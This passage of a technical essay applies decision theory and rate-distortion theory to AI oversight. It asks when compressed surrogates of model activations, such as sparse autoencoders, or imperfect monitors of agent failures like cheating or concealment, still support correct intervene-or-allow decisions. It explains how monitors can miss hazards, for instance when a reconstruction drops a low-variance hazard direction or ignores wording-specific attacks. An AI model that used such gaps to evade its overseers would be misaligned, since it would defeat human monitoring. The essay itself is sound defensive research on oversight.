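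Their new example has three states, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. One action pays 1 in state 1, another pays 1 in state 2, and nothing pays in state 0. Two signals, X₁ and X₂, take the value 0 with these probabilities and the value 1 otherwise:

| State | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

X₂ carries 0.656 bits about the state and X₁ carries 0.311, but X₁ is worth 1/2 and X₂ is worth 3/8. Much of the information in X₂ is about state 0, where the choice of action makes no difference. In state 1, where the choice matters, the best rule picks the right action two-thirds of the time with X₁ and one-third with X₂ (if it breaks a tie in favour of state 2).

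Blurring states 0 and 1 together before generating X₂'s signal also produces X₁, since 2/3 is the average of 1 and 1/3. Noise added to a signal's input can sometimes help an ideal reader, although noise added to its output never can. The ordering of activation, code and labels therefore doesn't apply to changes made before the activation is computed. If an overseer has each prompt paraphrased before the model reads it, the new activation is not a garbling of the old one, and it could be better or worse for a given decision.

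### Three states: a signal that wins every pairwise comparison and still loses

With three or more states, one signal can look better on every standard measure and still fail to dominate. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, gives a small example with monitoring of AI agents in mind. The states are benign behaviour and two kinds of failure, A and B, which might be cheating on a task and concealing something. Each monitor emits signal 1 or signal 2, and the probability of signal 1 is:

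| State | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Failure A | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Failure B | 4/5 | 11/15 |

P seems to separate the states better. Its KL divergence is larger for every ordered pair of states, here in bits:

| From the first state to the second | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, A | 0.322 | 0.029 |
| A, benign | 0.278 | 0.029 |
| Benign, B | 0.322 | 0.177 |
| B, benign | 0.278 | 0.163 |
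| A, B | 1.200 | 0.352 |
| B, A | 1.200 | 0.329 |

P also carries about three times as much mutual information when the states are equally likely, 0.185 bits against 0.058.

To see whether Q is a garbling of P, let u be the probability of reporting 1 after P's signal 1, and v the probability of reporting 1 after P's signal 2. Matching Q in the benign state requires (u + v)/2 = 1/2. Matching it in failure A requires u/5 + 4v/5 = 2/5. The only solution is u = 2/3 and v = 1/3. In failure B this garbling reports 1 with probability (4/5)(2/3) + (1/5)(1/3) = 9/15, but Q does so with probability 11/15, so Q is not a garbling of P.

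A suitable garbling does exist for any two of the three states. For example, setting u = 8/9 and v = 1/9 matches benign and B. P's ROC curve is therefore at least as high as Q's in every two-state comparison, and an auditor who drew all three pairs of curves would find nothing wrong. But each pair needs a different garbling, and the overseer does not know which pair contains the true state.

Blackwell's theorem implies that Q is better than P for some decision. Suppose the three states are equally likely, and intervening has a value of 1 in either failure and −2 if the behaviour is benign, while doing nothing has a value of 0. Intervening is worthwhile when the probability of failure exceeds two-thirds. With P, that probability is exactly two-thirds after either signal, because A makes signal 1 less likely by the same amount as B makes it more likely, so P is worth 0. With Q, the probability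 of failure is 69% after signal 1 and 63% after signal 2, so the overseer should intervene after signal 1, which makes Q worth 2/45, or about 0.044.

P helps distinguish failure A from failure B but gives no information about whether a failure has occurred. An overseer who already knew that one had occurred, and had to guess whether it was A or B, would be right 80% of the time with P and 67% with Q.

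Liu proves that P never dominates Q, however many independent observations of the same case the overseer collects from each monitor. The proof considers the outcome in which all n of Q's signals are 2, which is (6/5)ⁿ times as likely under A as under benign behaviour, and (8/15)ⁿ times as likely under B. The product of these two ratios is (16/25)ⁿ, and every possible outcome of P's n signals has a pair of ratios with the same product. If P dominated Q, a garbling would produce Q's outcome by mixing outcomes of P, so the pair for Q would be a weighted average of pairs for P. But pairs with a fixed product lie on a hyperbola, and the average of different points on a hyperbola lies strictly above it, so the garbling could use only outcomes of P whose pair matches Q's exactly. For an outcome with m 2s, a match requires 4²ᵐ = 9ⁿ, which is impossible because one side is a power of 2 and the other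 a power of 3.

The result refutes a conjecture by Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz about when one signal dominates another in large samples. But Q still loses its advantage in the intervention problem when there are two observations. P is then worth 0.12 and Q about 0.066, because two matching signals from P suggest a failure of one kind or the other. Q is then worth more for some other decision, though it may be one that no overseer would face.

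Another of Liu's examples concerns monitors that report which of two failures, A or B, has occurred. If a monitor doesn't recognise the failure, or there is none, it reports "nothing" with probability 10%, "A" with 45% and "B" with 45%. A strong monitor recognises A 40% of the time and B 80% of the time. A weak one recognises A 39% of the time and B only 10%. The strong monitor is better at recognising both failures, yet the weak one is not a garbling of it. Suppose failure A, failure B and the benign state are equally likely, and that intervening, compared with leaving things alone, gains 2 in failure A, gains 1 in failure B and loses 3.2 in the benign state. The overseer then does best not to intervene after any report from the strong monitor, so that monitor is worth 0. Intervening whenever the weak monitor reports "A" gains 0.098 on average. The weak monitor mistakenly reports "A" in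 40.5% of B failures, against 9% for the strong one, and these mistakes help with this decision because both failures call for intervention.

### Le Cam's deficiency: how much is missing

Dominance is all or nothing, and most pairs of signals fail it in both directions. Lucien Le Cam's answer, in the 1960s, was to measure how closely one signal can imitate another. Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam Theory on the Comparison of Statistical Models*, defines the deficiency of P with respect to Q as:

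δ(P, Q) = min over garblings M of max over states s of TV((PM)(s, ·), Q(s, ·))

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The deficiency is zero exactly when P dominates Q.

A small deficiency limits the extra risk in every decision problem with bounded losses. Take any rule for Q, and let the overseer with P apply it to the output of the best garbling M. In state s, the extra expected loss is:

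Σ over y of [(PM)(s, y) − Q(s, y)] × (loss of the rule's action after y in state s)

Suppose losses in state s lie between 0 and B(s). The positive brackets add up to at most δ, and each multiplies a loss of at most B(s). The negative brackets can only reduce the total. So the extra loss in state s is at most δB(s), and the extra risk is at most δ times the average of B(s) over the prior. If all losses lie between 0 and 1, the extra risk is at most δ. Le Cam also proved the converse, that no smaller number would work for every decision.

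In Liu's three-state pair, the deficiency of P with respect to Q is 1/30. The best imitation of Q from P reports signal 1 with probabilities 0.533, 0.367 and 0.700 in the three states, each 1/30 away from Q's probability. The largest loss in the intervention problem is 2 in the benign state and 1 in each failure state, which averages 4/3. The bound on the extra risk is therefore (4/3)(1/30) = 2/45, which equals the amount by which Q beats P in this problem. The deficiency of Q with respect to P is about 0.153. So P is a nearly adequate substitute for Q in every decision, while Q is a much poorer substitute for P, even though Blackwell's order ranks neither above the other.

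The useful measure of a surrogate is its deficiency with respect to the activation, since the activation always dominates the surrogate. Surrogates A and B in the earlier four-activation example both had an FVE of 0.98. B has a deficiency of 0 because its reconstructions determine the original activations. A has a deficiency of 0.5, the same as a signal with no information about harm, because it loses the sign of the second entry.

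The bound can be loose for any one decision. The code that merges c and d has a deficiency of about 0.069. In the original allow-or-block problem, the resulting bound on the information gap is 0.100, but the actual gap is zero. When the loss for allowing a harmful answer rises to 50, the bound is 0.239 and the gap is 0.1775.

van Rooyen shows how to compute deficiency by linear programming when signals have finitely many values. Outside such cases Mariucci notes that exact calculations are rare, and statisticians usually settle for upper bounds. Activations with thousands of continuous entries are a hard case, because an overseer would need to know how they are distributed in each state.

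### Does "every decision" ask too much?

Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, calls Blackwell's order very restrictive and lists many papers that rank signals for narrower classes of decisions. Blackwell himself introduced comparisons limited to a fixed number of actions. An overseer who can only allow or block has no reason to reject a surrogate because it does worse on a decision with five actions. But Xia shows that limiting decisions to two actions gives the same ranking as Blackwell's order whenever the columns of the better signal's table are linearly independent. Liu's pair satisfies this condition, and the decision for which Q was better had only two actions.

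*Prior-Free Blackwell* (Rosenthal, 2025) relaxes the order in a different way. It considers a decision-maker who sees how often each signal occurs across a whole population and then prepares for the worst mix of states consistent with those frequencies. More pairs of monitors are comparable under this criterion, but P and Q are still not. If an overseer runs monitor P once on each of a million agents, half the signals will be 1 whether all the agents are benign or all are failing, with equal numbers of A and B. Monitor Q distinguishes these two populations, with frequencies of 50% and 57%, but cannot distinguish the benign population from a failing one with 70% A and 30% B.

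The case for the strict standard is that overseers cannot list their future decisions. A laboratory may train one SAE and use it for years, while the losses, the base rate and the available actions all change. Any one of these changes was enough to make merging c and d raise the expected loss. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, identify another drawback of relaxing the standard. Blackwell's order has two equivalent descriptions, one in terms of the value of a signal and one in terms of how further information turns one set of posteriors into another. Yang and Yang prove that under Bayes' rule no strictly weaker order has both. An overseer who cares about a narrower class of decisions therefore can't use the search for a garbling as a shortcut, and has to compare values within that class.

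Even so, the strict order usually leaves two surrogates unranked. An overseer who doesn't know the exact losses can often give a range for them. At a 5% base rate, with a loss of 1 for blocking a harmless answer, the flag is better than the certifier if the loss for allowing a harmful answer is between 9.5 and 28.5. The certifier is better outside that range. An overseer who is confident that this loss is between 10 and 25 can therefore choose the flag, although Blackwell's order does not rank the two.

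## Rate-distortion theory: what compression under squared error discards

Blackwell's order compares surrogates that already exist, while rate-distortion theory gives the length of the shortest code that reaches a stated accuracy. Claude Shannon founded the theory in 1948 and extended it in a 1959 paper. It implies that, for Gaussian activations and squared error, the shortest code leaves out the directions with the least variance first, whether or not a decision depends on them.

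### The rate-distortion function

The rate of a code is the average number of bits it uses per activation. Its distortion is the average of some penalty d(h, ĥ) for rebuilding h as ĥ. The rate-distortion function is the smallest mutual information between original and reconstruction that keeps the distortion at or below D:

R(D) = min I(h; ĥ) over all rules p(ĥ | h) with E d(h, ĥ) ≤ D

Shannon proved that a code needs at least R(D) bits per activation to achieve distortion D, and that codes can achieve it with only slightly more if they encode long blocks of independent activations together. A code that encodes one activation at a time, as an SAE does, generally needs more bits.

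Rate-distortion theory takes the penalty d as given. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) point out in *The information bottleneck method* that choosing the penalty also determines which features of the signal matter.

For a single Gaussian coordinate with variance σ² and squared error, the function is:

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ² / D) if D is below σ², and 0 otherwise

Each additional bit divides the error by four. With no bits at all, the decoder returns the mean and the error equals the variance.

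### Reverse water-filling

Now let the activation have several independent Gaussian coordinates with variances σᵢ². A code divides the total error D among them, leaving an error Dᵢ in each, and its rate is the sum of ½ log₂(σᵢ² / Dᵢ). Reducing Dᵢ by a small amount ε costs about ε / (2 Dᵢ ln 2) bits, so improvements are cheapest where the error is largest. If two coordinates that receive bits had different errors, the code could save bits by letting the smaller error grow and shrinking the larger one by the same amount. In the best code, all coordinates that receive bits therefore have the same error θ, called the water level. A coordinate with variance below θ already has an error below θ without any bits, so it receives none:

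Dᵢ = min(θ, σᵢ²), with θ chosen so that the Dᵢ add up to D

Suppose an activation has a topic coordinate with variance 99 and a hazard coordinate with variance 1, both with mean zero. The overseer should block exactly when the hazard coordinate is positive, which happens half the time. At a total squared error of 2, the water level is 1, so the topic coordinate gets ½ log₂ 99 = 3.31 bits and the hazard coordinate gets none. The FVE is 98%, but an overseer that sees only the reconstruction can do no better than chance at deciding when to block.

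At a total error of 0.5, the water level is 0.25 and the hazard coordinate gets ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. Its reconstruction has a correlation of √(1 − 0.25) = 0.866 with the original. Two Gaussian variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. Here that is 30°/180°, so the reconstruction has the wrong sign one time in six.

| Code | FVE | Bits on topic | Bits on hazard | Wrong decisions |
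|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, total 2 | 98% | 3.31 | 0 | 50% |
| Squared error, total 0.5 | 99.5% | 4.31 | 1 | 16.7% |
| Squared error, total 0.002 | 99.998% | 8.30 | 4.98 | 1% |
| Sign of the hazard coordinate only | 0.6% | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The last code uses one bit for the sign and makes no errors. The code at 99.5% also uses one bit for the hazard coordinate, but that bit approximates the coordinate's size as well as its sign. If the overseer could accept one wrong decision in six, less than one bit would be enough. Enttsel and Corlay (2026), in *Model-Aware Rate-Distortion Limits for Task-Oriented Source Coding*, give the standard formula for the rate of a yes-or-no variable, H₂(q) − H₂(e), where q is the probability of yes, e is the tolerated error rate and H₂ is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable in bits. With q at one half and e at one sixth, the rate is 0.35 bits.

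The code can keep a direction even if it has a small share of the variance. It drops a direction with variance v only if the total error is at least the sum of min(v, σⱼ²) over all directions, including that one. In the example this sum is 1 + 1 = 2. If the activation instead had 100 directions with 1% of the variance each, the sum would equal the total variance, and a code with an FVE of only 50% would give every direction half a bit.

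Measurements on language models suggest that both situations can occur. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the direction a probe uses to separate true from false statements had between 0.5% and 1.1% of the variance at layer 25 on five tasks, and between 3% and 29% on four others. A direction with 1% of the variance is well above average in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a Gaussian code with a high FVE would usually keep it. The exception is a model in which one direction has nearly all the variance. In the Qwen-2.5-7B activations that Delisle and Tan studied, a direction with 1% of the variance outside the main direction has about 0.001% of the total, far less than the share their SAEs left unexplained.

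### Measuring distortion on the state

Dobrushin and Tsybakov (1962) and Witsenhausen (1980) studied what happens when the encoder sees one thing but the receiver cares about another. For an overseer, the encoder sees the activation h, and the penalty is the loss from taking action a in state s. The indirect rate-distortion function is:

R(D) = min I(h; a) over all rules p(a | h) with E loss(a, s) ≤ D

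The encoder has no access to s, but it can calculate the average loss given the activation, E[loss(a, s) | h]. Using this average as the distortion gives a problem of the ordinary form, in which the distance between h and ĥ no longer appears. For example, take the earlier losses of 10 for allowing a harmful action and 1 for blocking a harmless one. If an activation implies a 30% probability of harm, the average loss is 3 for allowing and 0.7 for blocking.

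Miguet, Dupraz and Mary (2026), in *Operational Indirect Rate-Distortion Functions for Classification Tasks*, show that if the best rule is unique, the rate required for the lowest possible risk is the entropy of that rule's output. In the earlier example with activations a to d, the overseer should block after a or b, which together make up 12.5% of cases, and allow after c or d. Transmitting that choice takes 0.54 bits per request.

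### Decide first or compress first

There are two obvious ways to build such a code. In estimate-and-compress, the sender computes the best estimate of the state from the full activation and then compresses that estimate. In compress-and-estimate, the sender compresses the activation under a general-purpose penalty, such as squared error, and the receiver estimates the state from the result. An SAE used for oversight is a case of compress-and-estimate, since researchers usually train it before anyone has specified the decision. Enttsel and Corlay note that not yet knowing the decision is the main reason for compressing first.

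They also show that neither method is best in general. Their example has a state that is equally likely to be +1 or −1, observed with Gaussian noise of variance 1. Compressing the observation first wastes bits on the noise, while guessing the state first discards how confident the guess was, which is useful when the code is allowed to make some errors.

*On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* (Furutanpey and Bunte, 2026) calculates how many bits a code can save by using the confidence of each guess as well as the guess itself. Suppose the best guess about a yes-or-no state is right 95% of the time in half the cases and 55% of the time in the other half, so it is wrong in 25% of cases overall. If the receiver tolerates 30% errors, a code given only the guesses needs 0.531 bits per case, while a code also given the confidence needs 0.337. The second code needs fewer bits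 because it can mostly reverse uncertain guesses, which raises the chance of error by only 10 percentage points, compared with 90 for a confident guess. When the receiver requires the lowest possible risk, discarding the confidence before coding loses nothing, because the code then cannot reverse any guesses.

Miguet and colleagues derive which coordinates an encoder drops when there are two states and the coordinates are independent and Gaussian within each state. An encoder trained for squared error first drops the coordinates with the smallest total variance, while one trained for the classification task first drops those with the smallest δ²/σ², where δ is the difference between the coordinate's means in the two states and σ² is its variance within a state. The task-trained encoder gives no bits to a coordinate with the same mean in both states, however much that coordinate varies.

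Miguet and colleagues then trained compressors on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Naming the class takes at most 6.64 bits. When compressors were trained to reconstruct the image, reconstruction quality kept improving as the rate increased, but the accuracy of a classifier fitted to the code peaked at about 30 bits and then fell. They conclude that training for reconstruction made the code harder for a standard classifier to learn from. In the terms used for Li and Shen's four risks, the fall is therefore more likely an accessibility or fitting gap than an information gap. These compressors used absolute error and a perceptual penalty, so the result is not specific to squared error.

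### The information bottleneck

Tishby and colleagues proposed letting the state define the penalty. Their information bottleneck looks for a code that minimises:

I(h; z) − β I(z; s)

The first term is the rate, and the second rewards information about the state. The number β sets the exchange rate between them. When β is zero, every activation gets the same code, and larger values buy finer distinctions. The best encoder satisfies:

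p(z | h) ∝ p(z) exp(−β KL[p(s | h) ‖ p(s | z)])

The penalty for giving activation h the code z is thus the KL divergence between the posterior given h and the posterior given z. This penalty follows from the objective, so it doesn't have to be chosen in advance. Two activations with the same posterior, such as a and b in the earlier example, are treated identically at every β, even if they are far apart as vectors.

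Whether it is better to merge activations c and d depends on β. A code that merges a and b but keeps c and d apart has a rate of 1.42 bits. Merging c and d as well reduces the rate by 0.875 bits and loses 0.0037 bits of information about harm. Of these two codes, the one that also merges c and d is better under the objective when β is below about 237.

The information bottleneck is the indirect rate-distortion problem with logarithmic loss, as Enttsel and Corlay note. It therefore has the same limitation as mutual information. A change in the loss table can make merging c and d lead to large losses without changing the bottleneck objective. The bottleneck also requires knowing how s and h occur together, so someone must be able to identify the state in many cases.

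### How many bits a whole family of decisions needs

An overseer who cannot list future decisions may still know some distinctions that none of them will use. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, work out the rate for this situation. They group inputs into equivalence classes and consider every prediction task whose answer has the same probabilities for all inputs in a class. Let M(h) be the label of the class that contains h. If there are countably many classes and M has finite entropy, the smallest rate that keeps the extra logarithmic loss at or below δ bits on every such task is:

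Rate(δ) = H(M) − δ, or zero if δ exceeds H(M)

Lossless prediction on the whole family therefore takes H(M) bits, the entropy of the class label.

The proof uses the fact that naming the class is the hardest of the tasks. Every other task depends on h only through M, so the code can lose at most H(M | z) bits of information about that task, where H(M | z) is the remaining uncertainty about the class. Conversely, a code that leaves at most δ bits of uncertainty about the class must carry at least H(M) − δ bits.

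The full sequence of ten fair coin tosses takes 10 bits to encode. If no task depends on the order of the tosses, the class label is the number of heads, which takes about 2.7 bits. If every future decision in the topic-and-hazard example depends only on the signs of the two coordinates, there are four equally likely classes, so 2 bits are enough. The squared-error code at 99.5% FVE uses 5.31 bits and still gets the hazard sign wrong one time in six.

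Dubois and colleagues built an image compressor on this principle, treating images as equivalent if they would have the same caption. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it used less than a thousandth as many bits as JPEG without reducing classification accuracy. The saving depends on choosing the right equivalence. An overseer who treated paraphrases of a request as equivalent could discard the wording, but would then miss an attack that works only with a particular wording.

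### Several tasks in one code

Furutanpey and Bunte study codes that must serve a fixed list of tasks, each with its own tolerated risk. To adapt one of their examples to oversight, suppose requests have severity scores from 0 to 5, all equally common, and a surrogate reports only whether the score is 0–1, 2–3 or 4–5. An overseer who intervenes at 2 or above, or at 4 or above, can always decide correctly from the surrogate's report. An overseer who intervenes at 3 or above will be wrong at least one time in six, because the report doesn't distinguish scores of 2 from scores of 3.

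Counting bits would not reveal the problem, because the surrogate can support thresholds 2 and 4 together, which takes 1.58 bits, but not thresholds 2 and 3 together, which takes only 1.46 bits.

Adding a task can also change the best code even when the best guess stays the same. In the confidence example, a code with access to the confidence saved bits by making its mistakes on uncertain cases. Suppose a further task has the same best guess, but the cases that are uncertain for one task are confident for the other. Every mistake then falls on a case that is confident for one of the tasks, and the required rate rises from 0.337 to 0.531 bits, the same as for a code without access to the confidence.

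Another of their examples has the opposite result. For a single task, an encoder that receives only the class of each input can match one that receives the full input, at any error rate. They then add a task whose best prediction is also the class, but for which some mistakes are worse than others. At one set of tolerances, the full-input encoder needs 0.635 bits and the class-only encoder needs 0.819. The difference disappears if the original task allows no errors. A surrogate that preserves every best action can therefore be a poor starting point for further compression.

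Their experiments with trained image codes gave mixed results. On ImageNet, they trained one code to preserve a classifier's predictions for 30 broad groups and another to preserve its predictions for 240 finer classes as well. They allowed accuracy to fall by up to three percentage points on the groups and five on the finer classes. The code trained only on the groups used 0.198 bits per pixel, and its accuracy on test images fell by more than both limits. The other code used 0.267 bits per pixel and stayed within both limits.

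On CIFAR-100, however, a code trained to preserve only a classifier's outputs for 20 broad groups kept much of the information needed to distinguish the 100 finer classes. An existing classifier for the finer classes did worse on the code's output than a classifier refitted to that output, although the code was the same in both cases. A code trained for one task must keep what that task needs, but it may keep more. The only way for an overseer to find out whether it did is to fit a readout to the code and test it on the additional task.

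### Does the theory apply to sparse autoencoders?

Researchers often describe training SAEs as a rate-distortion problem. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) uses the average number of active features as the rate. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) treats the total size of the feature activations as a budget that features compete for. Neither quantity is a number of bits. For example, a feature that is active at the same strength on every token adds to both quantities but takes no bits to transmit, because the receiver already knows its value.

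*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) estimates the number of bits in a sparse code. With L₀ active features out of D, and B bits for the strength of each, the code takes at most about L₀(B + log₂ D) bits. For an SAE on GPT-2 small with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activation entries at the same precision would take 5,376 bits, but this comparison favors the SAE, which explains only 93% of the variance. The paper also considers a dictionary with one feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active for each sequence, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits.

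A code with fewer active features can take more bits. Suppose two concepts each occur independently on 10% of tokens. An SAE with one feature for each concept has an average of 0.20 active features per token, and encoding each feature separately takes 0.938 bits per token. Adding a third feature that replaces the other two on tokens with both concepts lowers the average to 0.19 but raises the code length to 0.954 bits.

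Counting active features also favours merging concepts. Mencattini and colleagues analyse a toy model in which concepts are on or off and have perpendicular directions. With two features for three concepts, an SAE must either drop a concept or combine it with another. Combining X with Y gives a lower error than dropping X exactly when Y occurs with X more often than without X. If Y is a question about explosives and X is a harmful purpose, the combined feature is right when both are present. For an innocent question about explosives, the error is the same whether the feature is on or off, because it either adds a harmful purpose or misses the explosives. The toy model leaves out most of the geometry of real activations, but the effect comes from how often the concepts occur together and does not depend on low variance.

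SAE codes are also far from the shortest possible. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) describes a compressor for GPT-2 small that measures size in actual bits and distortion by how well the model predicts the next token. At one layer, it matched the uncompressed model with 150 bits per token. The SAE's 1,405 bits is an upper estimate for a different goal, so only the rough difference in scale is informative.

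Part of the inefficiency comes from the encoder, which computes the code in a single pass. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity cannot recover every sparse code, even when the activation determines the code uniquely. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a slower method that selects features one at a time reduced the reconstruction error by 15% to 25% with the same decoder and number of active features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found that optimising the code separately for each sample recovered the true feature strengths more accurately.

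An inefficient code can be better for an overseer than an efficient one. Reverse water-filling describes the shortest code with a given error, but a longer code with the same error may keep the hazard coordinate, as surrogate B did in the earlier four-activation example. So the theory does not imply that an SAE with an FVE of 98% has lost any particular direction.

The Gaussian assumption matters even more. Among all variables with the same variance, a Gaussian one takes the most bits to encode under squared error. Suppose the hazard coordinate is just over 10 for one request in a hundred and zero for the rest. Its variance is still 1, but recording it exactly takes only 0.08 bits. The code can then leave the whole error of 2 in the topic coordinate, which takes 2.81 bits to encode. This code uses 2.90 bits in total, compared with 3.31 for the code that dropped the hazard coordinate, so a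 code that minimises squared error would now keep the hazard coordinate.

SAEs are designed for features like this, which are usually zero and occasionally strong. For a feature of strength a whose direction is perpendicular to the others, the training objective is (a − z)² + αz, which is minimized at z = a − α/2, or at zero if a is below α/2. The cut-off therefore applies to the feature's strength on each token rather than its variance over all text. An SAE that keeps the k largest entries also selects this way. A hazard feature that is weak whenever it is active can still disappear, however often it is active.

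Variance matters again when the dictionary is too small to hold every feature. Including a feature of strength a that is active on a fraction p of tokens reduces the average error by about pa², which is roughly the feature's variance if p is small. A very rare feature may therefore be left out, even if it is strong. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes how this can happen when a common feature varies along a curve, such as a circle. An SAE can keep reducing its error slightly by using more and more dictionary entries to cover the curve, possibly leaving fewer for rarer features.

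Delisle and Tan found a similar use of capacity in trained SAEs. Each SAE used 38 to 106 features to reconstruct the single direction with most of the variance, although one well-aligned feature could largely have covered it. When they removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error in the remaining directions fell by 33.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B with the same number of active features, but by 0.8% to 4.9% on the other models tested.

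The results about states and tasks (the indirect rate-distortion function, the information bottleneck and the theorem of Dubois and colleagues) need no Gaussian assumption and apply to any code. The sharp cut-off at the water level and the exact numbers of bits do not carry over to SAEs. But under squared error, a feature still counts only for the error it removes, however important it is to a decision. In the topic-and-hazard example, an FVE of 98% is compatible with decisions no better than a coin flip if the hazard coordinate is Gaussian, and with no wrong decisions if it is rare and strong.

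## Conditions under which small reconstruction error is enough

To be sure that a high FVE leads to good decisions, an overseer must also know, for example, how far requests lie from the decision threshold or how quickly losses change between nearby activations. Given this knowledge, a small error limits wrong decisions or extra risk. Below, e = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error and ‖e‖ is its length.

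### Decisions with a margin

Suppose the overseer blocks a request when a linear score w·h exceeds a threshold τ. Using ĥ instead of h changes the score by w·e, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that change:

|w·h − w·ĥ| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖e‖

The margin of a request is the distance between its score and the threshold, |w·h − τ|. If the margin is larger than ‖w‖‖e‖, ĥ and h give the same decision.

The average version holds for any positive number t:

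P(decision flips) ≤ P(margin ≤ t) + ‖w‖² E‖e‖² / t²

A decision can flip only if the margin is at most ‖w‖‖e‖. So for any t > 0, a flip requires either that the margin is at most t or that ‖w‖‖e‖ is more than t. By Markov's inequality, the probability that ‖w‖‖e‖ is more than t is at most the average of ‖w‖²‖e‖² divided by t². The probability of a flip is therefore at most this bound plus the probability that the margin is at most t.

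For example, if activations have a variance of 100, an FVE of 99% means an average squared error of 1. If w has length 1 and 3% of requests have a margin of 5 or less, then with t = 5, at most 3% + 1/25 = 7% of decisions flip. At an FVE of 90%, this bound rises to 43%.

In the earlier four-activation example, every margin was 1 and both surrogates had errors of length 1, so the bound gives no guarantee for either. Surrogate A lost the decision, but B kept it because its errors were perpendicular to w. To limit flips to 4% without knowing the direction of the errors, the average squared error would have to be 0.04, which corresponds to an FVE of 99.92%.

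*Prediction Limits and Koopman Closure of Geometry-Induced Soft State Abstractions* (2026) similarly bounds the loss case by case. It assigns each state to the class that reconstructs it best, and bounds the squared loss by a small number where the margin over other classes holds and by 1 where it fails. A small error for the right class does not guarantee that margin, because the other classes must also reconstruct the state badly.

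### Losses that change gradually

With more than two actions, or a rule that isn't linear, smoothness can replace the margin. Let ℓ(a, h) be the expected loss of action a given activation h, and assume that it changes by at most L per unit of distance between activations. Let a* be the best action for h and â the best action for ĥ. Then:

ℓ(â, h) ≤ ℓ(â, ĥ) + L‖e‖ ≤ ℓ(a*, ĥ) + L‖e‖ ≤ ℓ(a*, h) + 2L‖e‖

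The first and last steps use smoothness, and the middle step holds because â is the best action for ĥ. Averaged over requests, the extra risk is at most 2L·E‖e‖, which is at most 2L times the root mean squared error.

Suppose the probability of harm changes by at most 0.01 per unit of activation. With the usual losses of 10 and 1, L is 0.1. A reconstruction error with an average length of 1 then adds at most 0.2 to the risk. This limit is useful if 5% of requests are harmful, because allowing every request would then have a risk of 0.5.

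The bound depends on the absolute size of the error, so FVE alone does not determine the bound. If the activations had a variance of 10,000 and L were unchanged, an FVE of 99% would allow an average error length of 10 and an extra risk of 2.

Smoothness gives no useful guarantee in the four-activation example. The loss for allowing the answer falls from 10 to 0 between (7, 1) and (7, −1), which are 2 apart. L is therefore at least 5, and the bound is at least 10, which is no better than the largest possible loss. An overseer who wants to rely on smoothness has to show that the loss doesn't change this sharply between an activation and its reconstruction, and tests at sampled points can miss such a change.

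### Losses on the model's outputs

Sometimes the overseer cares only about what the model would do if it ran on the reconstruction, a construction that *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) calls the SAE-based proxy. Let P be the model's distribution over outputs given h, and Q its distribution given ĥ. For any loss between 0 and 1 that depends only on the output:

|expected loss under P − expected loss under Q| ≤ TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q) / 2)

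The first step follows from the argument used for Le Cam's deficiency. The second is Pinsker's inequality, which *A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference* (2022) also uses to limit differences between expectations. To prove the inequality, we choose the event whose probability differs most between P and Q and record only whether it occurs, which cannot increase the KL divergence. For a yes-or-no event with probabilities p and q, the divergence and its slope in p are both zero at p = q. Its second derivative in p is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is at least 4, so the divergence is at least 2(p − q)².

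A KL divergence of 0.02 nats therefore changes the expected loss by at most √0.01 = 0.1. The bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 2 nats. *On f-Divergences* (2018) compares this bound with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), which is tighter above 1.594 nats and always below 1.

Long answers weaken the guarantee. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) gives the bound √(n·KL/2) for n independent draws. Tokens in an answer are not independent, but their divergences add up if each is averaged over the preceding text as the original model would have written it. At 0.02 nats per token, a 200-token answer accumulates 4 nats. Pinsker's bound is then 1.41 and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is 0.99, so neither is very useful. Keeping Pinsker's bound at 0.1 for the whole answer would require an average of 0.0001 nats per token. A low divergence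 on web pages would not establish this, because the divergence has to be measured on the original model's own answers.

### Why the direction of an error matters

The output bound needs a KL divergence, while a reconstruction score gives a squared length. The Fisher information matrix F connects the two for small errors:

KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe

The model turns a list of scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) gives an exact formula for the divergence that results when the logits change by Δz:

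KL = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) Var_t(Δz) dt

Var_t(Δz) is the variance of the logit changes across possible next tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model predicts after a fraction t of the change. Adding the same amount to every logit gives zero variance, so it has no effect. When the error e is small, the variance is nearly constant in t and Δz is close to Je, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. The integral of (1 − t) from 0 to 1 is ½, which gives the approximation with F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities.

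The exact formula also gives a bound that holds for errors of any size. If all the logit changes lie within a range of width r, their variance is at most r²/4, so the divergence is at most r²/8. A reconstruction that changes no logit by more than 0.2 in either direction therefore has a divergence of at most 0.02 nats.

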